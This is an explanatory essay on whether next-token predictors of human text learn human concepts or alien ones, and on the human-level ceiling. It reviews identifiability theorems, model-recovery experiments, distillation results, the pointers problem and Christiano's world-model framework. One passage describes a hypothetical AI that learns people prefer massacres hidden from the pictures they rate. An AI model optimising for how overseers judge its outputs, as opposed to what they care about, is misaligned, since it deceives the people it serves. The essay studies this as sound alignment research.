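# Predicting humans without thinking like them: shared concepts, the human-level ceiling, and what both mean for interpretability

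## What it means to predict people, and the two questions this raises

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Developers train a neural network on an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people, adjusting the network so that the words people actually wrote become more probable. The finished model predicts human writing well, but researchers disagree about how. Some expect it to learn roughly the concepts people use, while others expect its concepts to be foreign even though its output looks familiar. Some also worry that a system that learned everything from people may never surpass them. Both questions matter to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does by examining the numbers inside it.

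### Training by prediction

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate the training with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In their simplified case only four words can follow, and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training then looks up the word that really came next and charges the model a penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". A model that had been certain and right would pay nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability of the true word falls towards zero. The average of these penalties over a text is the cross-entropy loss:

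L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(next word | all the words before it)

The sum runs over all T positions in the text. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the network's internal settings slightly in the direction that lowers L. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers.

The average penalty is lowest for a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose people who begin the phrase continue it with those four words in exactly the proportions the model above predicts. That model's average penalty is then 1.21. A second model also gives "all" the highest probability, but far too high, with 0.97 on "all" and 0.01 on each of the others. Its average penalty is 2.59.

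No person ever attempts the prediction task that language models are trained on. Leo Gao (2023), in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, points out that a model has to learn the exact proportions in which people choose between wordings that mean the same thing, and that much of the data consists of log files and other text no human wrote. Models also work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the scheme Gao describes, four spellings of "tree" that differ only in capitalization and a leading space count as four unrelated tokens, and all the meanings of "tree" have to share them.

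A model trained in this way is a predictor because its training rewards it for giving high probability to data it has not yet seen. The data is usually text, but the same method works on recorded chess moves or people's choices in an experiment.

### Representations, concepts and ontologies

Another of Jurafsky and Martin's sentences is "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by ...", where the missing word is "flowers". As a model processes the sentence, each word produces a pattern of internal numbers, called activations. That pattern is the model's representation of the input. If the patterns for "rose", "dahlia" and "peony" share something that the model uses whenever any of them appears, we can reasonably say that the model has a concept covering all three, meaning a way of grouping things that it uses in many contexts. An ontology is the whole set of concepts and hidden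 variables that a mind or a model uses to describe the world.

Ontologies can differ without anyone noticing. A florist sees the bloom of a dahlia as one flower, while a botanist sees it as a dense head of many tiny flowers. Both would finish the sentence with "flowers", so the answer alone does not show which of them gave it. Someone who had never seen a plant but had read many lists might also get it right.

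A model can also represent an ordinary quantity in a strange way. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, describes work at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks the number of characters already in the line as a position along a helical curve in a six-dimensional space, and it compares that count with the line's width by rotating one such curve against another. A typist wouldn't recognise this procedure but would understand a character count, and Alexander adds that the cells in the human brain that track location seem to use equally strange shapes. So when people call a model's internals alien, they may mean that the model encodes a familiar quantity in an unfamiliar way, or that it represents a quantity for which people have no concept. Patient decoding can resolve the first kind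 of strangeness, but the second should worry anyone who hopes to interpret a model.

### The world, the people and the behaviour

"Predicting people" covers several activities. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, in the newsletter AGI Friday (2026), presents an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that helps separate them. In it, doctors write case histories for a new disease that none of them understands. One doctor records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. The last few words are then hidden, and a model is asked to fill them in.

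A predictor can do well by modeling the world the doctor was writing about, working out how the disease develops and so expecting the fever. It can also model the doctor, learning what she checks, how she phrases things and what she wrongly believes. The note depends on both the illness and the doctor, so a predictor that had mastered both would get the lowest loss. Predicting her note is different from behaving like a doctor. A forger who only had to make a case history pass among genuine ones could use any believable symptom, without knowing any true fact about this patient.

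*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) bases its argument on this last difference. An imitator is judged by whether its behaviour resembles that of its sources, and it does not have to foresee exactly what they will do. Any nonsense word a person invents is a human output, because a human chose it. A predictor has to put probability on the very word that person is about to invent, which is far harder. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed in a comment under the essay that more than half the time people who speak of "imitation" mean models trained by prediction. The usage is understandable because a predictor can easily be used as an imitator, by repeatedly drawing a word at random according to the model's probabilities and adding it to the text.

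Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further and denies that these systems model the world. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that they mimic beings who have a model of the world, and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The case histories are evidence against the unqualified version of this claim, because predicting a written record of events largely requires predicting the events themselves. Sutton's argument about action is stronger. A model that only reads never acts and then observes what follows, and he considers that kind of experience the basis of real knowledge.

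### Base models and what comes after them

Prediction is only the first stage in making the systems that the public uses. A model that has gone through only this stage is a base model. In the sequence Jurafsky and Martin describe, developers next train it on instructions paired with good responses, still using cross-entropy loss. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than matching an example. The reward may be based on people's preferences between two answers or on a check that needs no human opinion, such as whether a proof is correct or a program runs.

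Sutton thinks human text is the wrong place to start, but Patel argues in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that training on human text and reinforcement learning complement each other. He points out that models trained with reinforcement learning have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and argues that they could not have done so by reinforcement learning from scratch. A system has to produce a right answer now and then before there is anything to reward, and a base model that has absorbed human mathematics can do that. Patel compares this with two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo, which began with records of human games, and AlphaZero, which began without them, both became better than the best human player, though AlphaZero was the stronger of the two.

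AlphaGo shows that starting from human data need not limit a system that can also learn from results. We can't tell from it how far the program could have got by predicting human data alone. Similarly, when one of today's language models solves a problem that no mathematician had solved, its success may be due to prediction, to later training with rewards, or to the combination, so the solution alone doesn't show what a base model can do.

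### Two claims

The first claim is that two systems could predict the same human behaviour equally well while using different concepts, as the florist and the botanist do for the dahlia. Theorems about how far a model's predictions determine its representations are directly relevant to this claim. Yudkowsky argues less formally for a stronger conclusion. He says that predicting all of that text is a different and harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking the way humans do.

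Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that human brains also work at predicting their inputs, so the two tasks differ less than Yudkowsky suggests. In his view, the differences between brains and models are in the data they have to predict, their architecture and their limits on computation, and these can push a model towards human-like thinking or away from it. That seems right, and it is consistent with the modest form of the first claim, that accurate prediction does not *force* a model to share human concepts. A model might still share nearly all of them for some other reason, but we can't infer that from its accuracy.

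The second claim is that a model that works by modelling humans may stay at the human level. The argument is that a model gets the lowest loss by giving high probability to what people wrote, and people wrote only what they knew or believed. So on this argument, a model that matched them perfectly could not lower its loss by learning anything more. Patel, sympathetically restating Sutton's case, says that such a model comes to rely on human-derived concepts, and that one trained on the data of 1900 could not have come up with relativity.

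The case histories count against this thesis as a claim about every predictor of human text, since predicting the course of a disease can take more understanding than recording it. The thesis is more plausible if it covers only models that work by modelling humans. Christiano suggested testing how far a given model fits that description by having it predict the outcome of a news story in two ways. In the first, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts a person reasoning step by step about how the story will turn out. To the extent that the second method does better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. He expected each method to do better in some respects, and he regarded the balance as an empirical question for models short of the theoretical limit.

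"Human level" can also refer to either what a model knows or what it outputs. A model might have a better theory of the bat farmer's disease than any doctor and still, when asked for a case history, write the note of a doctor who has no theory. Its internal knowledge would be superhuman at forecasting the disease, but its output would not. The same difference arises if the part of a model that answers questions is what researchers call a human simulator, a component that works out what a human would conclude and reports that.

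### An apparent dilemma

Together, the claims seem to imply a trade-off between how capable a model is and how well people can interpret it. If the model uses human concepts, people may be able to interpret it, but it may have learned those concepts by modelling humans and may be limited to their level. A model with its own concepts has no obvious limit, but people may understand little of what they find inside it.

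Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) contains a version of this idea. It is Hubinger's own interpretation of the views of Olah, a leading interpretability researcher. Olah had noticed that stronger image-recognition networks tended to have clearer concepts than weaker ones. He thought the weaker networks lacked the capacity to express the concepts they needed and used confused ones instead. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until models reached roughly human performance, and he guessed that beyond that point the concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien". The early part of this trend is based on networks Olah had examined, but the later part is conjecture, as it almost had to be in 2019.

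The same account shows why the conjecture matters. Olah hoped that people might use a predictive model as a microscope, by training it on a mass of data, letting it take no actions, and looking inside to see what it has learned about the world. This would be most useful where the model has discovered something people do not know, but that is also where its concepts are most likely to be unfamiliar. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (John Wentworth, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which human concepts cannot be translated faithfully into a powerful system's ontology. Interpretability would then offer only weak correlations that fail in new situations, and people could not even give the system instructions that kept their meaning. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right in expecting such ontologies at about 10 to 20 per cent.

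But the two claims lead to this dilemma only with two further assumptions. The first is that a model uses one ontology throughout. Gao, however, can imagine a system whose main machinery makes its best guess about the world in alien terms, while separate, more human-like circuits predict humans. The second is that a model that shares people's concepts also shares their limits. But a model might describe the new disease entirely in terms of incubation, contagion and fever, which any doctor understands, and still forecast its course better than any doctor could. Nor would using concepts nobody recognises guarantee a better forecast.

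## Same predictions, different internals

The florist and the botanist both finish the sentence about dahlias with "flowers", though they divide up the plant differently. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence, here a single answer, fits more than one account of what produced it. The same argument applies to models that predict people.

1. Whatever one procedure can compute, other procedures can compute through different intermediate steps.
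2. Training by prediction scores a model only on its outputs.
3. So a low loss is compatible with many sets of intermediate steps, including steps that no person takes.
4. Nothing else about training favours the steps that people take.
5. So a model that predicts people well probably does not work the way they do.

The first three lines are enough to support the weaker claim that accuracy alone cannot show that a model shares people's concepts. Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion also requires that nothing else about training favours human steps, which is the premise most open to doubt. The first premise also needs qualifying, because for one common kind of model the predictions determine more of the internals than one might expect.

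### Computing the same function, and computing it the same way

Cognitive scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. In *What is Cognitive Science*, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn (1998) objected to the idea that psychology aims to predict behaviour. If it did, he pointed out, much of the work would already be done, because we can predict that people who fall off a building will accelerate at roughly ten metres per second squared. That prediction is accurate, but it applies equally to any falling object.

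A theory of how the mind works has to match the mind's process as well as its outputs. Two programs are *weakly equivalent* if they always give the same output for the same input. They are *strongly equivalent* if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and occur in the same order.

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example by his fellow philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when someone types in those numbers, and then returns 126 for 6. It might be computing

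(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

or it might be running a program that ends by adding 2n − n where this one adds n. Both programs return 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8, and they will agree on every number anyone ever tries. Yet one of them doubles n and then subtracts, a step the other never takes. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller disagrees, and I think any interpretability researcher would have to side with him, because the two descriptions make incompatible claims about what the computer does between input and output. No behavioural evidence can decide between them. Only evidence about the intermediate states can.

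The example also contains a more ordinary difficulty. Someone who had seen only the first five outputs would have guessed that the computer repeats its input. More data would correct that guess, which fails at the sixth number, but no amount of data can settle the choice between n and 2n − n.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined the most extreme case, a machine whose memory contains every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time its partner finishes a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line from it. It seems as intelligent as anyone to its partner, but it only searches a list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, so one system could be intelligent and another not, even if the two would behave identically in every possible situation.

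Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects that conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. His objection matters for defining intelligence, but the underdetermination argument depends only on the possibility that a table and a mind give the same answers by different means.

A more practical reply is that nobody could build the machine. In the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Stuart Shieber defends the Turing test, in which a computer has to converse as a person would, against the worry that a machine might pass it by memorising answers. He also wrote a paper on the subject, *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*. If each line of a conversation allowed only ten sensible replies, the table for a hundred-line conversation would need roughly 10^100 entries,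 and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A language model that handles text it has never seen can't be doing so by lookup, and must use a far more compact procedure. But there may be many compact procedures, just as Flanagan's two programs are both only one line long.

### What exactly equal predictions settle

Philosophers' examples allow any kind of machine. We can draw different conclusions if we compare only networks that turn their final activations into predictions in the same way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) compares such networks to study identifiability, meaning how far a model's predictions determine its internal representations.

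In the models they study, the network converts an input x, such as the text so far, into a list of M numbers, f(x), called the embedding. Each possible output y, such as a next word, has its own list of M numbers, g(y), called the unembedding. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a score, or logit, for that output. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

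p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y′, so the probabilities add up to one. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models, have this form, and so do many image classifiers. The network that computes f(x) can be arbitrarily deep and complicated.

If two such models, with the same outputs and the same M, give exactly equal probabilities for every output on every input, then f(x) = A f′(x), where f and f′ are the two models' embeddings and A is one invertible matrix that works for every input. This follows from a theorem from earlier work, which Nielsen and colleagues restate and prove. For a reference output y₀, the logarithm of the ratio between p(y | x) and p(y₀ | x) is f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)), because the sum at the bottom of the formula cancels. The two models' probabilities are equal, so these products must be equal too. M outputs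 whose difference vectors are linearly independent give M equations, which determine one model's embedding from the other's.

The requirement of independent directions is part of what mathematicians call the diversity condition. Neither the unembeddings nor the embeddings can all lie in a flat slice of the M-dimensional space. For the unembeddings, this takes at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 easily meets this minimum, with about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of at most a couple of thousand numbers.

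An invertible linear map can rotate, stretch or skew a space, but it can't fold or tear it. So if a researcher can read something from one model by taking a weighted sum of its activations, they can read it from the other model with different weights. At the last layer of these models, then, exact agreement in output leaves hardly any of the freedom to differ internally that Block's machine seemed to show. This is because a prediction contains much more information than a single answer. A language model gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of words at every step, even very unlikely ones, and exact agreement requires all of those probabilities to match.

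### What nearly equal predictions leave open

Separately trained models never agree exactly. The usual measure of how far apart their predictions are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra average penalty for using the second model's probabilities when the first model's are the true frequencies. For the two models of "So long and thanks for", the average penalties are 1.21 and 2.59, so the KL divergence is the difference, 1.38. It is zero only if the two models' predictions are identical. Training on cross-entropy loss amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the data and the model.

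Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' representations need not approach a linear match as the divergence between the models approaches zero. For any nonzero divergence, however small, there are two models at least that close for which no linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's.

Their construction works with as few as four labels and two dimensions. In the first model, the output vectors of labels A, B, C and D have length r and point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Every input belongs to one label, and its embedding is a vector of length 1 pointing in the same direction as that label's output vector. The second model is the same except that C and D swap places, along with the embeddings of their inputs, so that D is at 180 degrees and C at 270.

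No linear map takes the first arrangement to the second. Such a map would have to move C while keeping the arrows for A and B fixed, but a linear map of the plane that fixes two perpendicular arrows fixes every arrow.

Consider what each model predicts for an input that belongs to A. In the first model the logits for A, B, C and D are r, 0, −r and 0, so the probabilities are in the proportions e^r, 1, e^−r and 1. In the second model A and B have the same probabilities as before, while C and D have exchanged theirs. For inputs that belong to the other labels, too, the models differ only by exchanging one unlikely pair. The KL divergence therefore comes out the same for every input:

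KL = r(1 − e^−r) / (e^r + 2 + e^−r)

| Length r | Probability of the input's own label | Each label at a right angle | The opposite label | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.0066 | 0.000045 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 | 0.0005 |

As r grows, both models assign the right label a probability close to 1, and they differ only in how they divide the small remainder among the wrong labels. The embeddings do not change. If the data always pairs each input with its correct label, the two models have exactly the same cross-entropy loss at every r, because that loss depends only on the probability assigned to the label in the data. Nielsen and colleagues state as a corollary that, where each input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have representations that are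 far from linearly related.

The difference would matter to someone looking for concepts. Suppose that A and D are foods and B and C are poisons. In the first model, A and D are neighbours on the circle, so a straight line can separate the foods from the poisons. In the second, A is opposite D and B is opposite C, so no straight line can separate them. A researcher using a linear classifier would find a concept of food in the first model and miss it in the second, although the two models make almost the same predictions. The second model still contains the information, but only a more flexible classifier could extract it.

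Text differs from this example because it rarely has only one possible next word, so the corollary about perfect loss doesn't apply directly to language. Still, in most contexts a language model assigns very low probability to nearly all of its vocabulary, and Nielsen and colleagues point to these unlikely words as where models can make similar predictions but have different representations.

They also looked for the effect in trained networks by repeatedly training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with two-dimensional embeddings that they could plot. Trucks and automobiles were next to each other in every run, but the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run and between the automobiles and the horses in another. A measure of linear similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match was only 0.55 for these two networks.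 The example matches the theorem only loosely, because the networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.13, which is far from zero. It shows that equally good networks can differ internally, but not how often networks with nearly identical predictions do.

### A stricter standard of agreement

If very small probabilities cause the problem, a measure that is sensitive to them should solve it. Nielsen and colleagues define one based on how much the differences between two models' *log*-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs. On a logarithmic scale, one chance in 20,000 is far from one chance in 500 million. They prove that if two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, with zero meaning a perfect match.

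So close agreement in predictions does imply similar representations, if closeness is defined the right way. But the guarantee is hard to use in practice, because it is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions. That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, which is too far for the guarantee to be informative in any number of dimensions.

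Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, get a similar guarantee from a simpler measure, the typical size of the difference between two models' logits. In the four-label example this distance is r√2. It grows from 2.8 to 14.1 as r goes from 2 to 10, over the same range in which the KL divergence all but vanishes. They also show that a small KL divergence does force a small logit distance, provided that neither model ever gives any output a probability below some floor τ:

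(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

Dividing by τ makes the bound very loose. Even when r = 2, a mild case where the least likely label still has a probability of 0.014, the formula gives an upper bound of about 925 on the squared distance, while the true value is 8. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't have a floor above 1 in 50,000, and its real floor will be far lower. The guarantee for the ordinary training loss is therefore too weak to be useful.

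The 2025 experiments gave a more hopeful result. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, using twenty random starts for each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer. As the networks got wider, their predictions came closer together on the strict measure and their representations became more alike. These are toy networks, but other researchers report the same trend when they compare large models.

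All of these theorems compare models of a single class, and the main ones require the models to have the same number of dimensions. They also cover only the final embedding and the unembeddings. How far predictions determine earlier layers, where much interpretability work takes place, is an open problem. A brain isn't in the class, because as far as we know it has no list of M numbers for each word in a fixed vocabulary. So we can't use the theorems to determine whether a language model and a person who predict the same text represent it alike. Still, two networks that turn embeddings into probabilities in the same way are a favourable case for shared representations. If near agreement in their predictions isn't enough to make their representations alike, I think it wouldn't be enough for a network and a person without help from something else.

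### Finding the true model by its predictions

Vision scientists often hope that, in practice, enough behavioural data will show which model works most like human vision. They adjust each of several neural networks to predict people's judgements, then treat the best predictor as the best model of human vision. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this method on cases where they already knew the right answer.

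Avitan and Golan used a collection of about 4.5 million human judgements. For each judgement, a person had seen three photographs of objects and chosen the odd one out. Avitan and Golan took twenty vision networks and fitted a linear transformation to each network's final layer, so that the similarities between its representations predicted people's choices as well as possible. They also made each network's simulated answers as variable as people's. Then they generated artificial answers from one network at a time and tested how well all twenty networks, including the one that had generated the answers, predicted them. For this test, they fitted each network's transformation from scratch. If the method works, the network that generated the answers should predict them best.

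With a few thousand simulated trials, the method identified the network that generated the data less than 20 per cent of the time. With 100,000, already a large experiment, it succeeded less than half the time. Accuracy then levelled off below 80 per cent, even with 4.2 million trials. Picking one of the twenty networks at random would succeed 5 per cent of the time, so behaviour does carry a good deal of information about the network that produced it. But the remaining errors were systematic. The method repeatedly attributed other networks' data to a version of OpenAI's CLIP, and four of the twenty networks ranked, on average, worse than second at predicting their own answers.

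Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Adding ten more candidates brought the success rate down to about 70 per cent. Even on the easier task of identifying the kind of training the source network had received, such as with or without labels, the success rate was only 73.7 per cent.

The fitted transformation seems to be the main cause. It pulls every network's representation towards the pattern in the human judgements, which removes differences that would have distinguished the networks. Networks that it had to reshape heavily were especially hard to recover. When Avitan and Golan allowed less adjustment, they could identify the source more reliably, but the networks predicted real people's choices less well. Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, had warned of a similar "degrees of freedom" problem. If theorists can adjust a theory after the fact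 to fit any observations, its fit means little, so he wanted independent evidence for both the mind's fixed machinery and the procedures that run on it.

The exact percentages depend on this task and this set of networks, and better-chosen data might raise them. Avitan and Golan recommend showing people images on which the candidate models disagree, since trials on which they all agree can't distinguish them. Identifying the right model is also harder in real experiments than in the simulations, where the true model was always among the candidates. When the data comes from people, the true model is the human brain, which is never one of the candidates.

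### Does training pick one solution?

One objection is that training does not select at random among the solutions that fit the data. A network has a limited size, starts from random settings and changes in small steps, and many researchers believe that this process favours simple solutions. Pressure towards simplicity would tend to exclude needless steps such as those in Flanagan's 2n − n. If the pressure were strong enough, every network trained on the same data would end up with much the same procedure, and the alternatives would be of only philosophical interest.

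Some evidence supports this. Trucks ended up beside automobiles in every run on CIFAR-10, and wider networks resembled each other more. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that some researchers find linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy loss, although the paper's theorems give little reason to expect it. They suggest that something else about training, perhaps its early phases, may be responsible.

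The same paper describes distillation experiments in which the bias towards one solution was too weak. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher had learned to recognise 33 classes of bird in artificial images, and attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could read the attributes from its final layer with 92 per cent accuracy. Students with the same architecture then learned to match the teacher's class probabilities, using KL divergence as the penalty. They named the class correctly 93 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the teacher, but a linear classifier could recover the attributes from their final layer only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for guessing. Students that learned to match the teacher's logits instead scored 72 to 75 per cent on the attributes.

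The researchers found the same pattern in a simpler task with no attributes, where the difference between teacher and student cannot come from the teacher's explicit training on attributes that the students did not need. Teacher and student both classified 99.9 per cent of the points correctly, but their linear similarity was only 0.58, compared with 0.999 for students trained on logits. These networks are far smaller than a language model, with two-dimensional embeddings in the simpler task, and the researchers have yet to repeat the test on language models. So I take the result as a refutation of the idea that a simplicity bias *always* selects one solution, but as much weaker evidence about how strong the bias is in a very large model.

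Even if a bias toward simplicity were strong enough to select a single solution, the argument for human-like models would still have a gap, because people might not use the simplest solution. Buller makes this point with an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966, in which people seemed to search all of a short memorised list for a digit even after finding it. A researcher who assumed that the mind takes the most economical route would have wrongly predicted that they stop at the digit. How economical a method is also depends on the machine that runs it. A neural network can easily multiply thousands of numbers at once, which no person can do.

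The objection therefore also depends on the claim that the most efficient way for a network to predict people is to use the concepts people use. That could well be true of many concepts. If people group dahlias with roses, the grouping affects much of what they write, and a network that adopts it can predict many sentences. But if a concept has little effect on what people write, or the network can replace it with something more efficient, the pressure for efficiency could just as easily push the network away from the human way of thinking.

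## A person's judgement and the thing judged

Learning a concept that shapes much of what people write helps a network predict their writing. But their writing reflects the concept as they apply it, including their mistakes. Someone who mistakes a plastic fern for a living one will water it and complain that it never grows, and a model of this person has to predict the watering. So a model could learn a human concept exactly as people use it and still lack a concept of the thing they meant.

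### Sorting trees

Gao illustrates this argument with a model trained to predict what a camera will record next. In front of the camera, a person looks at one object after another and tries to decide whether each is a tree, using a mostly unconscious procedure that turns what they see into a verdict. The verdicts affect what the camera records, so if the person sorts often enough, an internal variable that tracks them improves the model's predictions. But a good enough fake tree will fool someone who knows little biology. To predict such mistakes too, the model must represent the person's procedure, which would help it much more than the concept of what is really a tree.

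This pressure can be strong. Suppose people call a certain fake tree a tree 95 times out of 100. A model that gives "tree" a probability of 95 per cent receives an average training penalty of 0.20 on their answers. A model that answered as a botanist would, and gave "tree" a probability of only 5 per cent, would receive an average penalty of 2.85.

The model may still distinguish the fake from a real tree. As with the doctors' case histories, it can lower its loss by modelling both the person's verdict and the object itself, since the same camera will also record whether the object drops its leaves in autumn and what a broken branch looks like inside. But it has no obvious use for a variable that combines the two, one that means "tree" in the person's sense but is right when the person is wrong.

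Lucius Bushnaq gives a reason to doubt this in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He points out that knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps you predict the errors students will make. That is convincing for arithmetic, where many wrong answers come from leaving out one step of the correct method. It is less convincing for a fake tree, because the mistake depends on how closely the fake resembles a tree. But someone who takes a botany course will start to sort differently, and a model that knows what the course teaches can predict how. The more such learning the data contains, the more it helps a model to have the concept people are working towards.

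### Three things "tree" could mean

The phrase "the human concept of a tree" is therefore ambiguous. It might mean the *sorting procedure* the person now uses to reach a verdict. It might mean the *refined concept*, the one they would reach through study they approve of, such as reading a biology textbook. People sometimes also use it for the *model's own account* of the object, assuming that a good enough account must contain trees. But that account uses whatever variables predict best, and none of them has to correspond to "tree".

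All three agree about an ordinary oak, but they come apart in harder cases:

| Object | Sorting procedure | Refined concept | Model's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing fibreglass oak | "Tree" | Not a tree | Resin and glass fibre, with no living cells |
| An old hazel with several thick stems | "Tree" or "shrub", depending on who looks and when | Perhaps no settled answer | Height, stems and growth, with no line between trees and shrubs |
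| A banana plant | Usually "tree" | Not a tree, if the person decides that trees need wood | A stem made of tightly rolled leaf bases |

The fibreglass oak is the simplest case, because the person would correct their judgement if they studied it, and the model's account already contains the relevant fact. The model could contain every fact about the hazel and still not settle whether the answer is yes or no. Only the sorting procedure gives a definite answer, and that answer may change from one day to the next.

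Most people would need a biologist to tell them that a banana plant's trunk contains no wood. Anyone who already thinks of trees as woody plants will then change their mind about calling it a tree. But someone else might reply that by "tree" they always meant anything tall with a trunk and a crown, and no further fact about bananas would prove them wrong. Gao raises the general difficulty that the refinement of a concept may never settle, may settle on something other than what is "actually" a tree, or may take far too long for anyone to finish. The refined concept may therefore not be well defined, although it is the one people seem to want.

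### Concepts as parts of a world-model

People care about the thing they are judging, not only about their verdict on it. A person who pays for a tree in a friend's memory doesn't want a fibreglass one, even if nobody would ever find out. This is a reason to keep the refined concept, even though it would be easier to settle for the sorting procedure.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why this is hard to make precise. He represents a person as an idealised decision-maker whose model of the world consists of variables connected by cause and effect. A utility function, u, assigns a score to each way those variables could turn out, and the person picks the action with the highest expected score. Most of the variables are *latent*, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. Our eyes register light, from which we infer trees, cars and other people. Nearly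 everything we care about is latent.

The person only has estimates of these variables, but wants the true values to be good. Wentworth wants strangers to be happy, not just to look happy to him, and he might hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living well, even if he never finds out. But a variable in someone's head has a true value only if something outside the head corresponds to it. His example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helper should do. The concept of a tree seems more likely to correspond to something real, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree tells you something about the others. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another mind's model of it, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means here.

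Wentworth's main illustration is an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if its news shows mass graves, but they don't notice a massacre that no picture reveals. The AI may conclude that people prefer massacres to be hidden. It would then have learned how people judge the pictures, when they wanted it to learn what they care about in the worlds.

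A helper trying to avoid this faces a dilemma. If it adopts the person's model of the world, the person's variables keep their meaning, but the helper also takes on the person's mistaken predictions. If it uses a better model, the variables may have no meaning in it. A review posted under the essay objects that people learn rather than keep a fixed world-model, so their values must already apply across many hypotheses about the world. This makes the dilemma less severe, since people still want trees after learning about cellulose. But someone still has to say how the person's values apply under each hypothesis, including those the person has never considered, which is much the same task as finding the refined concept.

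The review also notes that the problem closely resembles one de Blanc (2011) described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where a single agent replaces its own ontology. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc looks for a translation between the two corridors that makes movements and observations in each match those in the other as closely as possible. The best translation matches the ends with the ends and the cells beside them with the old inner cells. It splits the extra middle cell between the two old inner cells, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496.

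The agent's goal survives because there is still a right-hand end. But if it had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give the new middle cell a value of about one half, and it is hard to say what that value means. The same problem arises with the hazel. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

### Two world-models and the map between them

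Paul Christiano's formal treatment has two parties, a human and an AI, who see the same evidence but describe the world differently. The human's world-model is W = (S, P, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible histories of the world, as the human conceives of them.
- P gives the probability of each history before the human has seen anything.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O(s) is what the human would observe if history s took place.

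The AI has its own model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), with the same possible observations but different histories. The human may think in terms of solid objects and trees, while the AI's histories contain small parts that join and separate, and plants grouped differently.

Suppose someone asks a question q about a video ω. An ideally careful human works out which histories fit the video and then reads off the answer:

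HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The expression P(s | O(s) = ω) stands for the probabilities of the histories once the human has seen the video, and Answer turns them into ordinary language. What people would like from the AI is different:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

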